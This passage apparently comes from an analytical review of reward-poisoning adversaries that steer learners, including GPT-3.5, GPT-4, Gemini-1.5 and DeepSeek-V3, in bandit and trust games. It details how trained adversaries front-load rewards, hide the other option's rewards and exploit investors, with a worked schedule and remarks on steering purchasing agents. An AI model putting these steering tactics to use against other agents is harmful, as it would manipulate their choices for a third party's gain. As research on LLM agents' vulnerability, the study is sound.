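The bandit adversary is closed-loop, meaning it receives the learner model's internal state and can react to what a particular player has done. An open-loop adversary receives only the trial number and a count of what it has handed out so far, not the player's choices, though its training reward still depends on how the learner model responds.

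In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reacting to the player raised the target rate by six points. The advantage can be much larger in tasks with many situations. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that in such tasks, an attack that reacts to the learner's current values can succeed in polynomially rather than exponentially many steps.

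Dezfouli and colleagues used an open-loop adversary in a go/no-go experiment, in which people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared over 350 trials, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

### Playing against real people

In the real game, a person makes the choices instead of the learner model. On each trial, the adversary reads the learner model's internal state and assigns the rewards. The person then chooses an arm and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for no reward. The program passes the choice and the outcome to the learner model, which updates its state for the next trial.

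The learner model is therefore used in two ways. In training, it has to generate whole games by itself, with each choice depending on its own earlier ones. With a real person, it only has to track the history that person produces. If it predicts the next choice incorrectly, the person's actual choice corrects the history one trial later.

The researchers recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person received 40 cents plus one cent per smiling face, so the rewards in a whole game were worth about 25 cents. The table shows the average target rates, including two tests in which an adversary faced a type of player it had not trained for.

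| Adversary trained to steer | Against the learner model of Q-learners | Against the learner model of people | Against the real player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% | 73.4% (Q-learning program) |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% (157 people) |

The adversary steered the actual Q-learning program almost as well as it steered the imitation. Dan and Loewenstein's dynamic schedule, designed with full knowledge of the learning rule, had reached 70 percent against this type of player. So at least for a simple artificial player, recorded choices were a good enough substitute for knowing the rule.

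The adversary's 70 percent average against people is compared with an even split because no control group played without an adversary. An ordinary preference for one side is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap, since people who played a similar task with two equal planets chose the first 49 percent of the time. The hand-written algorithm of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reached 69.8 percent under the same budget, with different people from the same marketplace at the same pay rates. The trained adversary matched it without anyone having to guess what attracts people, but there is no sign that it did better.

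### What the adversary learned to do

Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games to see how each adversary worked. Against a Q-learner, the adversary gave the target arm only a few rewards in the first half of the game and gave the other arm none. This was enough to keep the player's probability of choosing the target at around 70 to 80 percent, because the player had found nothing better on the other arm. Towards the end, the adversary used up the other arm's rewards whenever the player was leaning towards the target. It also rewarded the target more often, to offset any reward the player happened to get from the other arm.

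In one game against the model of people, the adversary began by assigning the target a reward on every trial. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's choices. Meanwhile, it assigned the other arm's rewards to trials where the player was unlikely to see them. When the player switched away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the player returned.

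Another simulated player tended to alternate. After an unrewarded visit to the other arm, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the other arm just after the player had left it. The player's switching was so predictable that the adversary could hide rewards from it, even though frequent switching should make that hard.

### An attack fitted to one player works poorly on another

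The adversary trained for people reached only 55.2 percent against Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners reached 58.1 percent against people. Measured from an even split, the first effect was about a fifth as large as that of the adversary trained for Q-learners, and the second was just under a third as large as that of the adversary trained for people. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from details of how one type of player learns, and little from general principles such as rewarding the target early.

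Dezfouli and colleagues ran both tests on learner models, so the 58.1 percent is an untested prediction about people. The tests also don't separate two possible causes of failure. An adversary can read only the internal state of the learner model it trained with, because the model of people has ten cells and the model of Q-learners has five. In a transfer test, it presumably had to track an unfamiliar player using a learner model that represented the player's history inaccurately. Some of the loss may come from this inaccuracy, and some from a strategy that would not have suited the player even if that history had been represented accurately.

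The choice engineering competition also suggests that people and Q-learners respond differently. According to Technion UK (2025), the competition's most effective schedule was based on a model of choice called CATIE. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations used CATIE as the wrong model of the learner, and its schedules barely changed a Q-learner's choices.

Because attacks transfer poorly, a manipulator has to collect new records for each new type of victim. This partly protects a player whose choices are private, but it does very little to protect a product that anyone can query thousands of times. How well an attack would transfer between two similar players is still unknown. People and Q-learners are very different, but two language models that both settle early on one arm might be vulnerable to much the same schedule.

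### When the learner model has to extrapolate

The main weakness of the method is that the learner model trains on ordinary play, while the adversary uses it to predict choices in unusual games. If each arm pays on a random quarter of trials, five rewards in a row on the same arm occur about once in a thousand sequences of five visits. An adversary can produce such a run in every game. The learner model will still give a probability for the next choice, even though its training data contains few or no real players in that position.

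Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error, a term from research on learning from recorded data. Training the adversary makes the error worse, because training favors whatever changes the learner model's choices most. If the learner model wrongly predicts that some odd pattern of rewards will keep a player choosing the target, the adversary will tend to learn to use that pattern. The researchers kept their networks small to limit the problem.

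Extrapolation error may already have weakened the adversary against people. The adversary reached 76.4 percent against the learner model and 70 percent against the people that model was supposed to imitate. The researchers suggest that the people used for training may have differed from those used for testing, but extrapolation error would produce the same gap. The gap was only 0.4 points against Q-learners, where the researchers could generate training data from exactly the player they would later attack, so neither problem was likely to have much effect.

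Errors in the learner model weaken the attack because the adversary wastes rewards on tricks that don't work. They don't exaggerate its measured success as long as the final test uses real players. The attack therefore achieved the 70 percent, and a more accurate learner model might allow a higher rate. The same errors could exaggerate figures from simulation alone, such as the two transfer rates.

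### Good prediction can hide poor simulation

Researchers choose a learner model by how well it predicts the next choice in recorded games. The adversary then trains on games that the learner model plays by itself, which is a harder test of the model. Performance on the two tasks can differ widely, as shown by tests of Centaur, a much larger model of human players. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychological experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) measured prediction by giving Centaur a player's real history and asking for the next choice. They measured simulation by letting it play from the start, with only its own choices and their outcomes in the prompt.

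In one task, one arm paid on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent, and these rates swapped after trial 50. The models were meant to imitate simulated players that followed the Rescorla-Wagner update. Centaur predicted these players' choices better than Llama 3.1, the language model it was made from, did. But when the models played by themselves, Llama came closer to the right behaviour. Centaur responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the arm that had paid more often before the swap, and in others it chose the two arms about equally often.

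The result was similar in a task where people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a model designed for the task, but it did not show this effect when it played the task itself. In card sorting, which it was not trained on, it predicted and simulated human choices less well than the specialised model.

Namazova and colleagues explain the gap with a model that does not use rewards and repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. If a player changes arms on one trial in ten, the model predicts every choice except the changes, so it is right nine times out of ten. When the model plays on its own, it changes arms at random and never learns which one is better.

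An adversary could learn nothing from a learner model whose choices don't depend on reward, because all four reward assignments would always have the same value. Such a learner might still pass a test of how well it predicts a player's choices, especially if the player rarely switches. For DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 on equal planets, under the most predictable sampling, guessing that the model would repeat its last choice would have been right on roughly 97 percent of trials. The remaining trials carry most of the information about what makes these models switch, but they are a tiny part of the learner's training data.

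Centaur's failures do not show that the small networks of 2020 had the same fault. When the 2019 study let its networks play alone, they favoured the better button, as people did, but less strongly. The estimated preference was 0.19 in the network trained on healthy people and 0.27 in the people themselves. The competition's organisers argue in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that success in shaping choices can also be used to compare models of choice, alongside the usual measures of fit. By that standard, the learner model captured enough of the effect of rewards to move real players 20 points from an even split.

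Newer models that imitate human players predict choices better but still understate how much people differ. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behaviour in another. It outperformed a version of Centaur that they had rebuilt on the same base model, both on new people and, by a smaller margin, on tasks left out of its training. But in a two-armed bandit, its predicted regret varied less from person to person than real regret did. An adversary trained against such simulated players would encounter too few unusual ones, such as those who keep checking the other arm until the end.

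Dezfouli and colleagues propose a remedy for extrapolation error in experimental design generally. The experimenter tests the trained adversary on real subjects, adds those games to the data, retrains the learner model, and repeats until the subjects behave as intended. The researchers conjecture that this will often converge, but they did not try it. Each round with people requires paying a new group of participants, whereas a language model can play as many new games as the manipulator is willing to run.

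## What the adversary achieves in the bandit task

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since replaced. They first recorded 100 games of ordinary play for GPT-4 and 200 for each of the others, with a 25 percent chance of gold on each planet. They then used these records to train a separate adversary for each model, always with Planet X as the target.

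### Target rates before and after the attack

The last column of the table shows how much of each model's ordinary visiting of Planet Y disappeared under attack.

| | Target rate, ordinary play | Target rate, under attack | Fall in visits to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 87% |

Three of the models chose the target on more than 90 percent of trials. GPT-3.5 chose it on 68 percent, close to the 70 percent that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved with people. The rise in percentage points is a poor measure of how well a model resisted, because the models started from different levels. GPT-3.5's rate rose by 38 points, more than GPT-4's or DeepSeek-V3's, but it still chose Y on almost a third of trials.

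According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly in ordinary play and then stuck with one planet once it had given a reward. If GPT-4 did this in every game, its average of 57 percent would mean that it settled on X in somewhat more than half of its games and on Y in the rest. The adversary would only have to make sure that such a model settled on X, without changing its habits.

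This also suggests how Gemini-1.5 could go from preferring Y to almost never visiting it. In ordinary play, a planet has a 58 percent chance of giving gold at least once in its first three visits. An adversary can instead keep Y empty until the budget forces it to put gold there, so a model that starts on Y gets no reward for staying.

However, one published statistic does not fit this account of Gemini-1.5. Zhang and colleagues tested its preference for Y with a t statistic, which divides the difference between an average and 50 percent by the uncertainty of that average. They report −13.94 for about 200 games. With an average of 38 percent, this implies that the target rate's standard deviation across games was only about 12 points. If Gemini-1.5 had kept to one planet in each game, it would have been close to 48 points. Either Gemini-1.5 divided its visits in most ordinary games or the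 statistic is wrong. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives about 20 points, which agrees with their description of it as the more flexible model.

### How the adversaries spent their rewards

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the adversaries' tactics with two sample games for each model. Against GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the adversary gave X many rewards early on. After that it rewarded X only occasionally, mainly when the model began to choose X less often. It assigned Y's rewards to trials on which the model was unlikely to choose Y, which the researchers call "burning" them. These models rarely left X again, so the adversary could use up all of Y's rewards with little effect on their choices.

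The adversary for GPT-3.5 began in much the same way, with several rewards in a row on X. It then saved X's remaining rewards and used up some of Y's. Whenever GPT-3.5 visited Y, the adversary rewarded X to bring it back. This worked until X's rewards ran out, and then GPT-3.5 began to change planets.

Y's rewards are easiest to waste when the model nearly always repeats its last choice, because the adversary can predict when the model won't choose Y.

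### A schedule worked through

The two-equation learning model from the section on ordinary learning shows how much a few early rewards can influence an agent's later choices. In this example, the agent has a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 8, and gold counts as 1 and an empty visit as 0. Both planets start with a value of 0, so the agent is equally likely to choose either one first.

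Each reward on X closes a fifth of the gap between its value and 1. Five rewards in a row therefore raise the value of X to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and finally 0.67. The value of Y is still 0, so the agent's chance of choosing X next is

1 / (1 + e^(−8 × 0.67)) ≈ 0.995

Each unrewarded choice of X then reduces its value by a fifth. After five such choices, the adversary has given five rewards in ten trials, all in the first half. The value of X has fallen to 0.22, but the agent still chooses X with a probability of about 0.85.

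These ten trials are also a good time for the adversary to use up some of Y's rewards. If it places a reward on Y on each of trials 6 to 10, the agent's chance of finding the reward rises from 0.5 percent on trial 6 to 10 percent on trial 10. On average, the agent will find only about 0.2 of these five rewards.

The adversary now has 90 trials and 20 rewards per planet left. It can use all 20 of X's rewards by giving one on trial 11 and the rest at alternating intervals of four and five trials. It can place each of Y's rewards on the trial right after a reward on X, when the agent is most likely to choose X again. The table shows the whole schedule for an agent that chooses X every time.

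| Trials | Gold on X | Gold on Y | Value of X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | every trial (5 rewards) | never | rises from 0 to 0.67 | rises from 50% to 99.5% |
| 6–10 | never | every trial (5 rewards) | falls from 0.67 to 0.22 | falls from 99.5% to 85% |
| 11–100 | every fourth or fifth trial (20 rewards) | the trial after each reward on X (20 rewards) | varies between 0.13 and 0.38 | varies between 74% and 95% |

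Each planet has 25 rewards. The agent's chance of choosing X averages about 85 percent over the 100 trials. Given its chance of choosing Y on each trial, the agent would find between one and two of Y's rewards, compared with between three and four if the adversary had spread them evenly over the game.

The real target rate would be lower than 85 percent, because the calculation assumes that the agent chooses X whenever X has gold. The agent has only a 38 percent chance of choosing X on all of the first five trials. Later, each reward on X comes after several unrewarded choices of X, when the agent is most likely to choose something else. It would miss between four and five of those 20 rewards.

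A closed-loop adversary can correct for some of this. If the agent visits Y on the first trial, the adversary can extend the opening until the agent has found enough gold on X. It can also delay a reward on Y until the agent seems committed again. Each correction uses part of the budget, though, because a reward on X counts against the 25 even if the agent misses it.

Entrants in the choice engineering competition arrived at a similar plan by hand. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the winning designers, describes a fixed schedule that put the target's rewards early and either delayed the other side's rewards or hid them by placing them just after a reward, when the designers assumed people seldom change sides. Their best fixed schedule produced a target rate of about 64 percent in people, which was not significantly different from the result of the winning fixed schedule.

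### Why GPT-3.5 was harder to hold

The example agent sometimes leaves X after empty visits, as GPT-3.5 did. When X has a value of 0.25 and Y a value of 0, the agent has an 88 percent chance of choosing X. If it visits Y and finds gold there, the value of Y rises to 0.2 and the chance of choosing X drops to 60 percent. One more reward on X raises that chance to 83 percent, and a second raises it to 93 percent. After a single failure to hide a reward on Y, the adversary may therefore need two rewards on X to restore the agent's preference, provided the agent collects both.

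Frequent visits to Y also make such mistakes more likely. Under attack, GPT-3.5 chose Y 32 percent of the time. If the adversary had placed Y's 25 rewards at random, GPT-3.5 would have found about eight of them, compared with about one for DeepSeek-V3. The adversary can reduce this number by timing the rewards well, but only if it can predict when GPT-3.5 will switch.

The adversary's budget gets tighter as the game goes on. If it spends ten rewards on X at the beginning, it has 15 left for the remaining 90 trials, or one for every six trials. If it runs out, the agent's preference for X fades. Ten unrewarded choices of X lower the example agent's value for X from 0.30 to 0.03, and it then chooses X only 56 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 once X's rewards were gone.

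An agent with an unlimited inverse temperature never leaves the first planet where it finds gold, so it is much easier to keep on the target planet, X. If X has gold on every early trial and Y has none, the agent visits Y once on average before it reaches X. The expected target rate is 99 percent, and the adversary can assign its other rewards in almost any way.

GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 came closer to this agent than to the example agent, but they still visited Y five to seven times per game. A habit of repeating choices regardless of reward could explain this many visits. If a model starts on Y and has a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each unrewarded visit, it will spend ten trials there on average. If it starts on Y in half of its games, the target rate is about 95 percent. The habit would then slightly delay the model's switch to the target and keep it there for the rest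 of the game.

The example agent always drifts back towards an even split when the rewards stop, but real players need not. *Attractor Inversion* uses a recurrent network of four cells, small enough to map how its state changes from trial to trial, to analyse reward adversaries that play against people. It reports that the adversaries reverse the resting point of people's choices, the preference that players drift towards when they receive no rewards, rather than manipulating people one trial at a time. If a language model's resting point moved to the target in the same way, the model would still prefer X after the adversary stopped rewarding it altogether.

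Zhang and colleagues regard GPT-3.5's switching as a sign of robust decision-making that keeps taking in new information. The target rates only partly support this, because GPT-3.5 also had the strongest preference for Y in ordinary play. Its lower target rate could come from its flexibility, that preference or both. Gemini-1.5 also preferred Y and still reached 94 percent, so a preference for Y is not enough to block the attack. A second set of games with Y as the target would have shown how much the preference contributed. A rate of 90 percent or more for GPT-3.5 in those games would have made the preference the better explanation.

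### What the agent loses

With equal budgets, an agent that always chooses X has no regret. An agent with a target rate of 95 percent chooses Y five times, so it can miss at most five of X's rewards. If X has a reward on a quarter of those trials, which is typical, the agent misses one or two. The three models that the adversary controlled most completely therefore had almost no regret, which is the usual measure of loss.

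GPT-3.5's income is harder to predict. If X's rewards fell at random, GPT-3.5 would miss about eight of them during its 32 visits to Y. If Y's rewards also fell at random, it would find about eight there, for a total of 25. But the adversary was trying to hide Y's rewards, and if it had hidden all of them, GPT-3.5 would have collected only about 17. An agent that partly resists the attack can therefore earn less than one that gives in completely, because it misses rewards on X while finding few or none on Y.

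Human players who resisted the steering earned more rewards, partly because the hand-written algorithm of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues left many of the rewards on the side it steered players away from until the final trials, when players who were still exploring could find them. Players overall earned about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24.9 to 25.8 for the average. Players earned more under the competition's other, less successful algorithms, where those who divided their choices evenly averaged 30.6 rewards and the rest averaged 28.6.

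Totals above 25 are possible because a player who changes planets can collect rewards from both. In the worked schedule above, the two planets never have gold on the same trial, so a player who knew the schedule could collect all 50 rewards. From trial 11 onwards, an agent that visited Y once after every reward on X and then returned would collect 40 rewards, while an agent that stayed on X would collect 20. The schedule relies on players staying after a win, so it would fail badly against one who switched instead. A closed-loop adversary would probably respond to such a player by moving Y's rewards.

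An adversary can also hide a reward without reducing the agent's income. The algorithm of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues rewarded the non-target side only on trials when the target side also had a reward, except near the end. A player who chose the target when both sides had a reward could not have earned more by switching. Two schedules can therefore produce the same target rate while denying the agent very different amounts of income.

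Zhang and colleagues also found that people earned 1.07 more rewards per game than GPT-3.5 did in ordinary play, and 1.16 more than GPT-4. They call both differences significant, although the p-value for GPT-4 was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither difference shows that people chose better, since every strategy earns the same on average when both planets give rewards at random at the same rate. The human data came from earlier experiments with prearranged reward schedules, where switching sides at the right time can earn more, so differences between the games probably explain part of the gap.

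The harm this experiment measures is therefore control over the agent's choice. If someone steers a purchasing agent towards one of two equally good suppliers, its owner might lose nothing, but the favoured supplier would get nearly all of the orders. Whether the owner loses anything depends on differences between the suppliers that the rewards leave out, such as the price of later repairs.

Because the budget is equal, the experiment also cannot show whether an adversary could hold a model on a worse option. If X had 5 rewards and Y had 45, an agent that never left X after its first reward would collect 5 and have a regret of 40. This attack would be harder, because an agent that visited Y even occasionally would probably find a reward there and might settle on Y instead. It is not known how large a difference a rigid language model would overlook, but the answer matters more for financial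 loss than the target rates do.

### How much the result supports

The increases for GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are too large to be accidental, but the small differences between these models under attack mean little. Zhang and colleagues report running 50 games per model against each trained adversary in the trust game, but their main text does not give the number of attacked games for the bandit task. If it was also 50, a target rate of 94 percent could have a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so the order of the models at 93, 94 and 95 percent could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The standard error for GPT-3.5 would be at most 6.6 points, so its gap of 25 points or more from the other models would still be clear.

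The same reasoning applies to the baselines. If GPT-4 settled on a single planet in most of its 100 ordinary games, the standard error of its 57 percent would be close to 5 points, so it may have had no general preference for X.

The researchers used one story, with planets named X and Y, and one target planet. Language models can favour an option because of its letter or its place in the prompt, which can help or hinder the adversary. In their later work on rigidity, Wang and colleagues recommend systematically varying the prompt's structure to measure these effects. For the attack, this would mean swapping the planets' names and order and training adversaries to target each planet.

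It is also unclear whether the attack needed a trained adversary. Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with a simple hand-written schedule, a comparison Dan and Loewenstein made for their simulated Q-learner. One such schedule would assign no rewards to Y until the agent had found gold on X several times, then assign Y's rewards while the agent kept choosing X. If GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 settled on the first planet that gave them a reward, this schedule might work about as well as the trained adversary. In people, the best fixed schedule described in *Behind RaCaS* came within six points of the trained adversary's average.

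Whether the adversary needs training affects who could carry out such an attack. Training requires a learner model, some skill in reinforcement learning and thousands of recorded choices from the target model. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 choices for most of their models and 10,000 for GPT-4. A hand-written schedule requires only control over the feedback and the knowledge that the model tends to keep choosing an option that was rewarded early. Training might be worthwhile mainly against agents like GPT-3.5, whose switches between options the adversary has to predict.

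None of the four models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model might detect that it had not checked Y for 50 trials, or that its rewards had become much rarer. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from the history more efficiently. *Learning to Lie* (2025) gives reason for concern, although it used a different task, in which a language model sets how much influence each team member has. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were the most vulnerable to a learned attack, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the best at the task.

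Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bandit attack on newer models. The models Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 were still rigid when they had to answer with a single letter, which suggests that early rewards on the target would keep them choosing it too. This prediction is untested, because the 2026 experiments measured how the models learn without an adversary.

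## What the adversary achieves in the trust game

In the bandit task, giving a reward only uses up part of the adversary's budget. In the trust game, every unit the adversary repays as trustee comes out of its own earnings, and the investor can always keep its money. To profit, the adversary therefore has to repay enough to gain the investor's trust and then earn back more than it repaid.

### What an investor can expect to earn

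An investor that sends nothing is sure of 200 units over ten rounds, and sending money pays only when the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum. The share that equalises a round follows from setting the two players' earnings equal, where *I* is the investment and *p* the repayment share:

20 − *I* + 3*pI* = 3*I* − 3*pI*

*p* = (4*I* − 20) / (6*I*)

The result is zero for an investment of 5 units and negative below that, where no repayment can equalise the round.

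Each unit the investor sends is tripled, which adds two units to the players' combined earnings however the trustee divides them. If the investor sends *S* units in total over the ten rounds, the players together earn 200 + 2*S*. A reader can therefore calculate *S* from both players' published earnings.

The table gives totals over ten rounds for an investor that sends the same amount each time. A random trustee picks each of the five repayment shares, from 0 to 100 percent, equally often, so it returns half on average.

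| Sent each round | Share that equalises | Each player's total if equal | Investor's average total with a random trustee | Investor's total if the trustee returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | n/a | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 0% | 150 | 225 | 150 |
| 10 | 33% | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| 15 | 44% | 250 | 275 | 50 |
| 20 | 50% | 300 | 300 | 0 |

An equal outcome isn't always good for the investor. If the investor sends 5 units a round, an equal outcome leaves each player with 150 units, but the investor would have had 200 by sending nothing. With a perfectly fair partner, the investor profits only if it sends more than 10 units a round on average.

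### A trustee that wants money and one that wants equality

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the trustee, using the same combination of learner model and deep Q-learning as in the bandit task. The MAX adversary's training reward in each round was the money it kept. The FAIR adversary received a reward only in the last round, equal to minus the difference between the two players' total earnings. It could therefore leave single rounds unequal and make up for them later. This reward did not directly favor higher earnings, because two totals of 150 give the same reward as two totals of 300.

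Repaying makes sense for the MAX adversary only if it raises later investments. Suppose the investor sends 4 units, so that the trustee holds 12. Returning 75 percent costs the trustee 9 units. If the investor then sends 3 units more in a later round and the trustee keeps everything, the trustee has recovered its 9 units. Returning the same share of an investment of 20 would cost 45 units, and the investor couldn't send any more than 20 in later rounds. The trustee therefore gives up the least by repaying while investments are small, and it gains nothing by repaying in the last round.

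The adversary learned a strategy of this kind. To build the learner model, the researchers recorded 232 people playing with a random trustee. These people generally invested more after a higher repayment. The researchers then tested the MAX adversary on 209 people. The adversary began with high repayments and soon cut them sharply. When someone sent only about 4 units in an early round, it returned as much as 75 percent. In the last round, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the FAIR adversary.

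Another 155 people played with the FAIR adversary. It repaid more, people raised their investments over the rounds, and the final gap between the players was smaller than with the other two trustees. The same method therefore produced cooperation when the researchers changed only the training reward. The participants played for real money. Each unit was worth one cent, so anyone who never invested would have earned two dollars on top of the fixed payment.

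An invented game shows how early generosity can pay for itself.

| Rounds | Sent each round | Repayment share | Investor earns each round | Trustee earns each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10 | 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 4–9 | 16 | 25% | 16 | 36 |
| 10 | 16 | 0% | 4 | 48 |
| Total | 142 | | 175 | 309 |

The investor makes a profit in the first three rounds but finishes with 25 units less than if it had sent nothing. Unlike the bandit player, it can see everything that has happened so far, though not what the trustee will do next. Its history shows a loss in every round from round 4 on, and the adversary succeeds only because the investor keeps sending money anyway.

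### What the adversaries earned from language models

Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 games in which each of their four models played with a random trustee. They trained a MAX and a FAIR adversary for each model and ran 50 games per model with its adversaries. They compared the results with the human results from 2020.

The MAX adversary earned 377 units from GPT-3.5 and 273 from people. To earn 377, it must have received investments averaging at least 12.6 units a round. GPT-3.5 could have kept 200 units by investing nothing, and it ended with less than that unless it sent an average of almost 19 of its 20 units a round. At 15 units a round, for example, it would have finished with 123. People ended below 200 unless they sent more than about 13.6 units a round. Zhang and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 and people kept investing a lot despite low repayments.

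Gemini-1.5 did much better. Its adversary earned 205 units and Gemini-1.5 itself earned 224. These add up to 429, so Gemini-1.5 must have sent about 11.5 units a round, and the adversary must have returned about 40 percent of the tripled money. Although the adversary was trained only to enrich itself, it left Gemini-1.5 with a small profit. Training still helped the adversary, because a random trustee facing the same investments would have earned about 172 units and left Gemini-1.5 with 257.

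In the games with a random trustee, Gemini-1.5 raised its investment more steeply after high repayments than any other player. This habit probably explains why its adversary repaid so much. If an investor sends much less after a poor repayment, a trustee that keeps too much too early loses money.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sent little, and their MAX adversaries earned less than the models did. The adversaries occasionally had to offer high repayments to keep these models investing. But the gap in earnings exaggerates how well the models played, because an investor that sends nothing keeps its 200 units and always finishes 200 ahead of the adversary. Exploitation is better measured by whether the investor ends with less than those 200 units.

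With the FAIR adversary, people and the adversary both earned a lot, and their totals were similar. GPT-3.5 kept sending fairly large amounts even though the adversary repaid little or nothing in the early rounds. The adversary then repaid more towards the end to even out the totals. Gemini-1.5 raised its investments after early high repayments and settled at a moderate level. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 steadily reduced their investments even when they received moderate repayments, so both sides earned little.

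Zhang and colleagues write that every MAX adversary kept investments higher than the FAIR adversary did. This is doubtful for people, because in the 2020 results the FAIR adversary repaid more and investments rose over the rounds. The earnings are safer evidence than this claim about investments.

The experiment also can't fully distinguish a resistant model from a poorly trained adversary. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10 units in the recorded games, so the learner models fitted to them had few examples of what they do after a large investment. An adversary trained on such data could hardly learn how to get them to invest that much. With further training on games between the adversary and these models, the adversary might have found repayments that do so.

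### When caution is not robustness

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent the random trustee more than half of their money, even after it had returned 80 percent or more, which suggests that their low investments were not a defence against exploitation. The random trustee returns 1.5 units on average for each unit sent, so an investor that sends *I* of its 20 units expects to finish the round with 20 + *I*/2 and does best on average by sending everything. Over ten rounds, full investment earns 300 units on average, and it earns less than the 200 units guaranteed by sending nothing in only about 7 percent of games. An investor that never sends more than half gives up at least 50 of the 100 units it could expect to gain.

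The models could not know in advance that the trustee was random, so some caution in the early rounds was reasonable. DeepSeek-V3 was also right to react little to single repayments, because a random trustee's last repayment doesn't help predict its next one. However, it settled on the wrong level of investment.

When the FAIR adversary splits earnings equally, the investor must send more than 10 units a round to end with more than the 200 units it could keep by sending nothing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent that much.

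The adversary could not have exploited a model that never sent anything. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, found models that come close to this. Their game also had ten rounds and tripled the money sent, but the sender had 10 dollars in each round. The receiver was a program that always returned the same share of the tripled sum. The researchers told the models that the receiver stayed the same and how many rounds remained. They also varied one word in the prompt to tell the model to be helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking.

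The table converts their results into dollars. A sender that never sends anything ends with 100 dollars, whatever the receiver does.

| | Maximise profit, receiver returns nothing | Maximise profit, receiver returns half | Maximise profit, receiver returns everything | Seek risk, receiver returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 135 | 225 | 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94 | 125 | 210 | 60 |
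| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74 | 125 | 195 | 47 |
| o1-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Best possible | 100 | 150 | 300 | 100 |

When the task was to maximise profit, the two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, sent nothing or almost nothing. They got a perfect score with a receiver that returned nothing, but only about a third of the possible income with one that returned everything. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, lost about 7 dollars finding out that the first receiver returned nothing. But because it was willing to try sending money, it earned 125 dollars more with the generous receiver than it would have by sending nothing.

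An investor that sends nothing can't learn how the trustee would behave, because the trustee has no money to return. In a later round, o3-mini cited its history of zero transfers and zero returns as a reason to keep sending zero. Similarly, an agent that has settled on one planet in the bandit task stops learning what the alternatives would pay.

These models' caution also varied with the wording of the prompt. With the single word "risk-seeking" in the prompt, o3-mini sent all 10 dollars in every round to a receiver that never returned anything, and ended with zero. When instructed to maximise profit, it described the exchange as a one-shot game, although the prompt gave the number of rounds. Li and colleagues conclude that these models confused maximising profit with short-term self-interest.

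A robust investor would send a lot to a random or fair trustee and withdraw from an exploiting one. One such investor might send all 20 units each round until a repayment falls below half, and then send nothing for the rest of the game. A trustee that knows this rule earns most by returning half for nine rounds and nothing in the last. The trustee then earns 330 units and the investor 270, well above the 224 that Gemini-1.5 earned from its adversary. However, a random trustee soon makes a low repayment by chance, so the investor stops early and averages only about 225 units, compared with the 300 it would have averaged by continuing to invest.

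Game theorists call this kind of rule a grim trigger. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used one as a baseline in a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The benchmark calls this a trust game, although neither player invests money. The grim trigger averaged 1.811 points a round. Only Qwen3-max (1.867) and GPT-5-mini (1.836) did better, and DeepSeek-v3.2 came last with 1.648. Strong models from 2025 were therefore often no better than a simple rule at handling a changing partner.

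### Why GPT-3.5 was hard to steer and easy to exploit

GPT-3.5 chose the target planet less often under attack than the other three models, yet it lost the most in the trust game. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to its tendency to explore, which kept it trying other planets but also led it to take risks with its money. This explains the first result better than the second, because a model that explores should also try sending less, especially when large investments keep losing money.

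The bandit data suggest another explanation. In ordinary play, GPT-3.5 changed planets more often than GPT-4, by about 27 percentage points after unrewarded visits and almost 30 points after rewarded ones, so its extra switching had little to do with whether the last visit was rewarded. It is hard to keep such a player on a target because rewards have limited influence on its choices. In the trust game, the same weak response to feedback means that the player keeps sending money after poor repayments.

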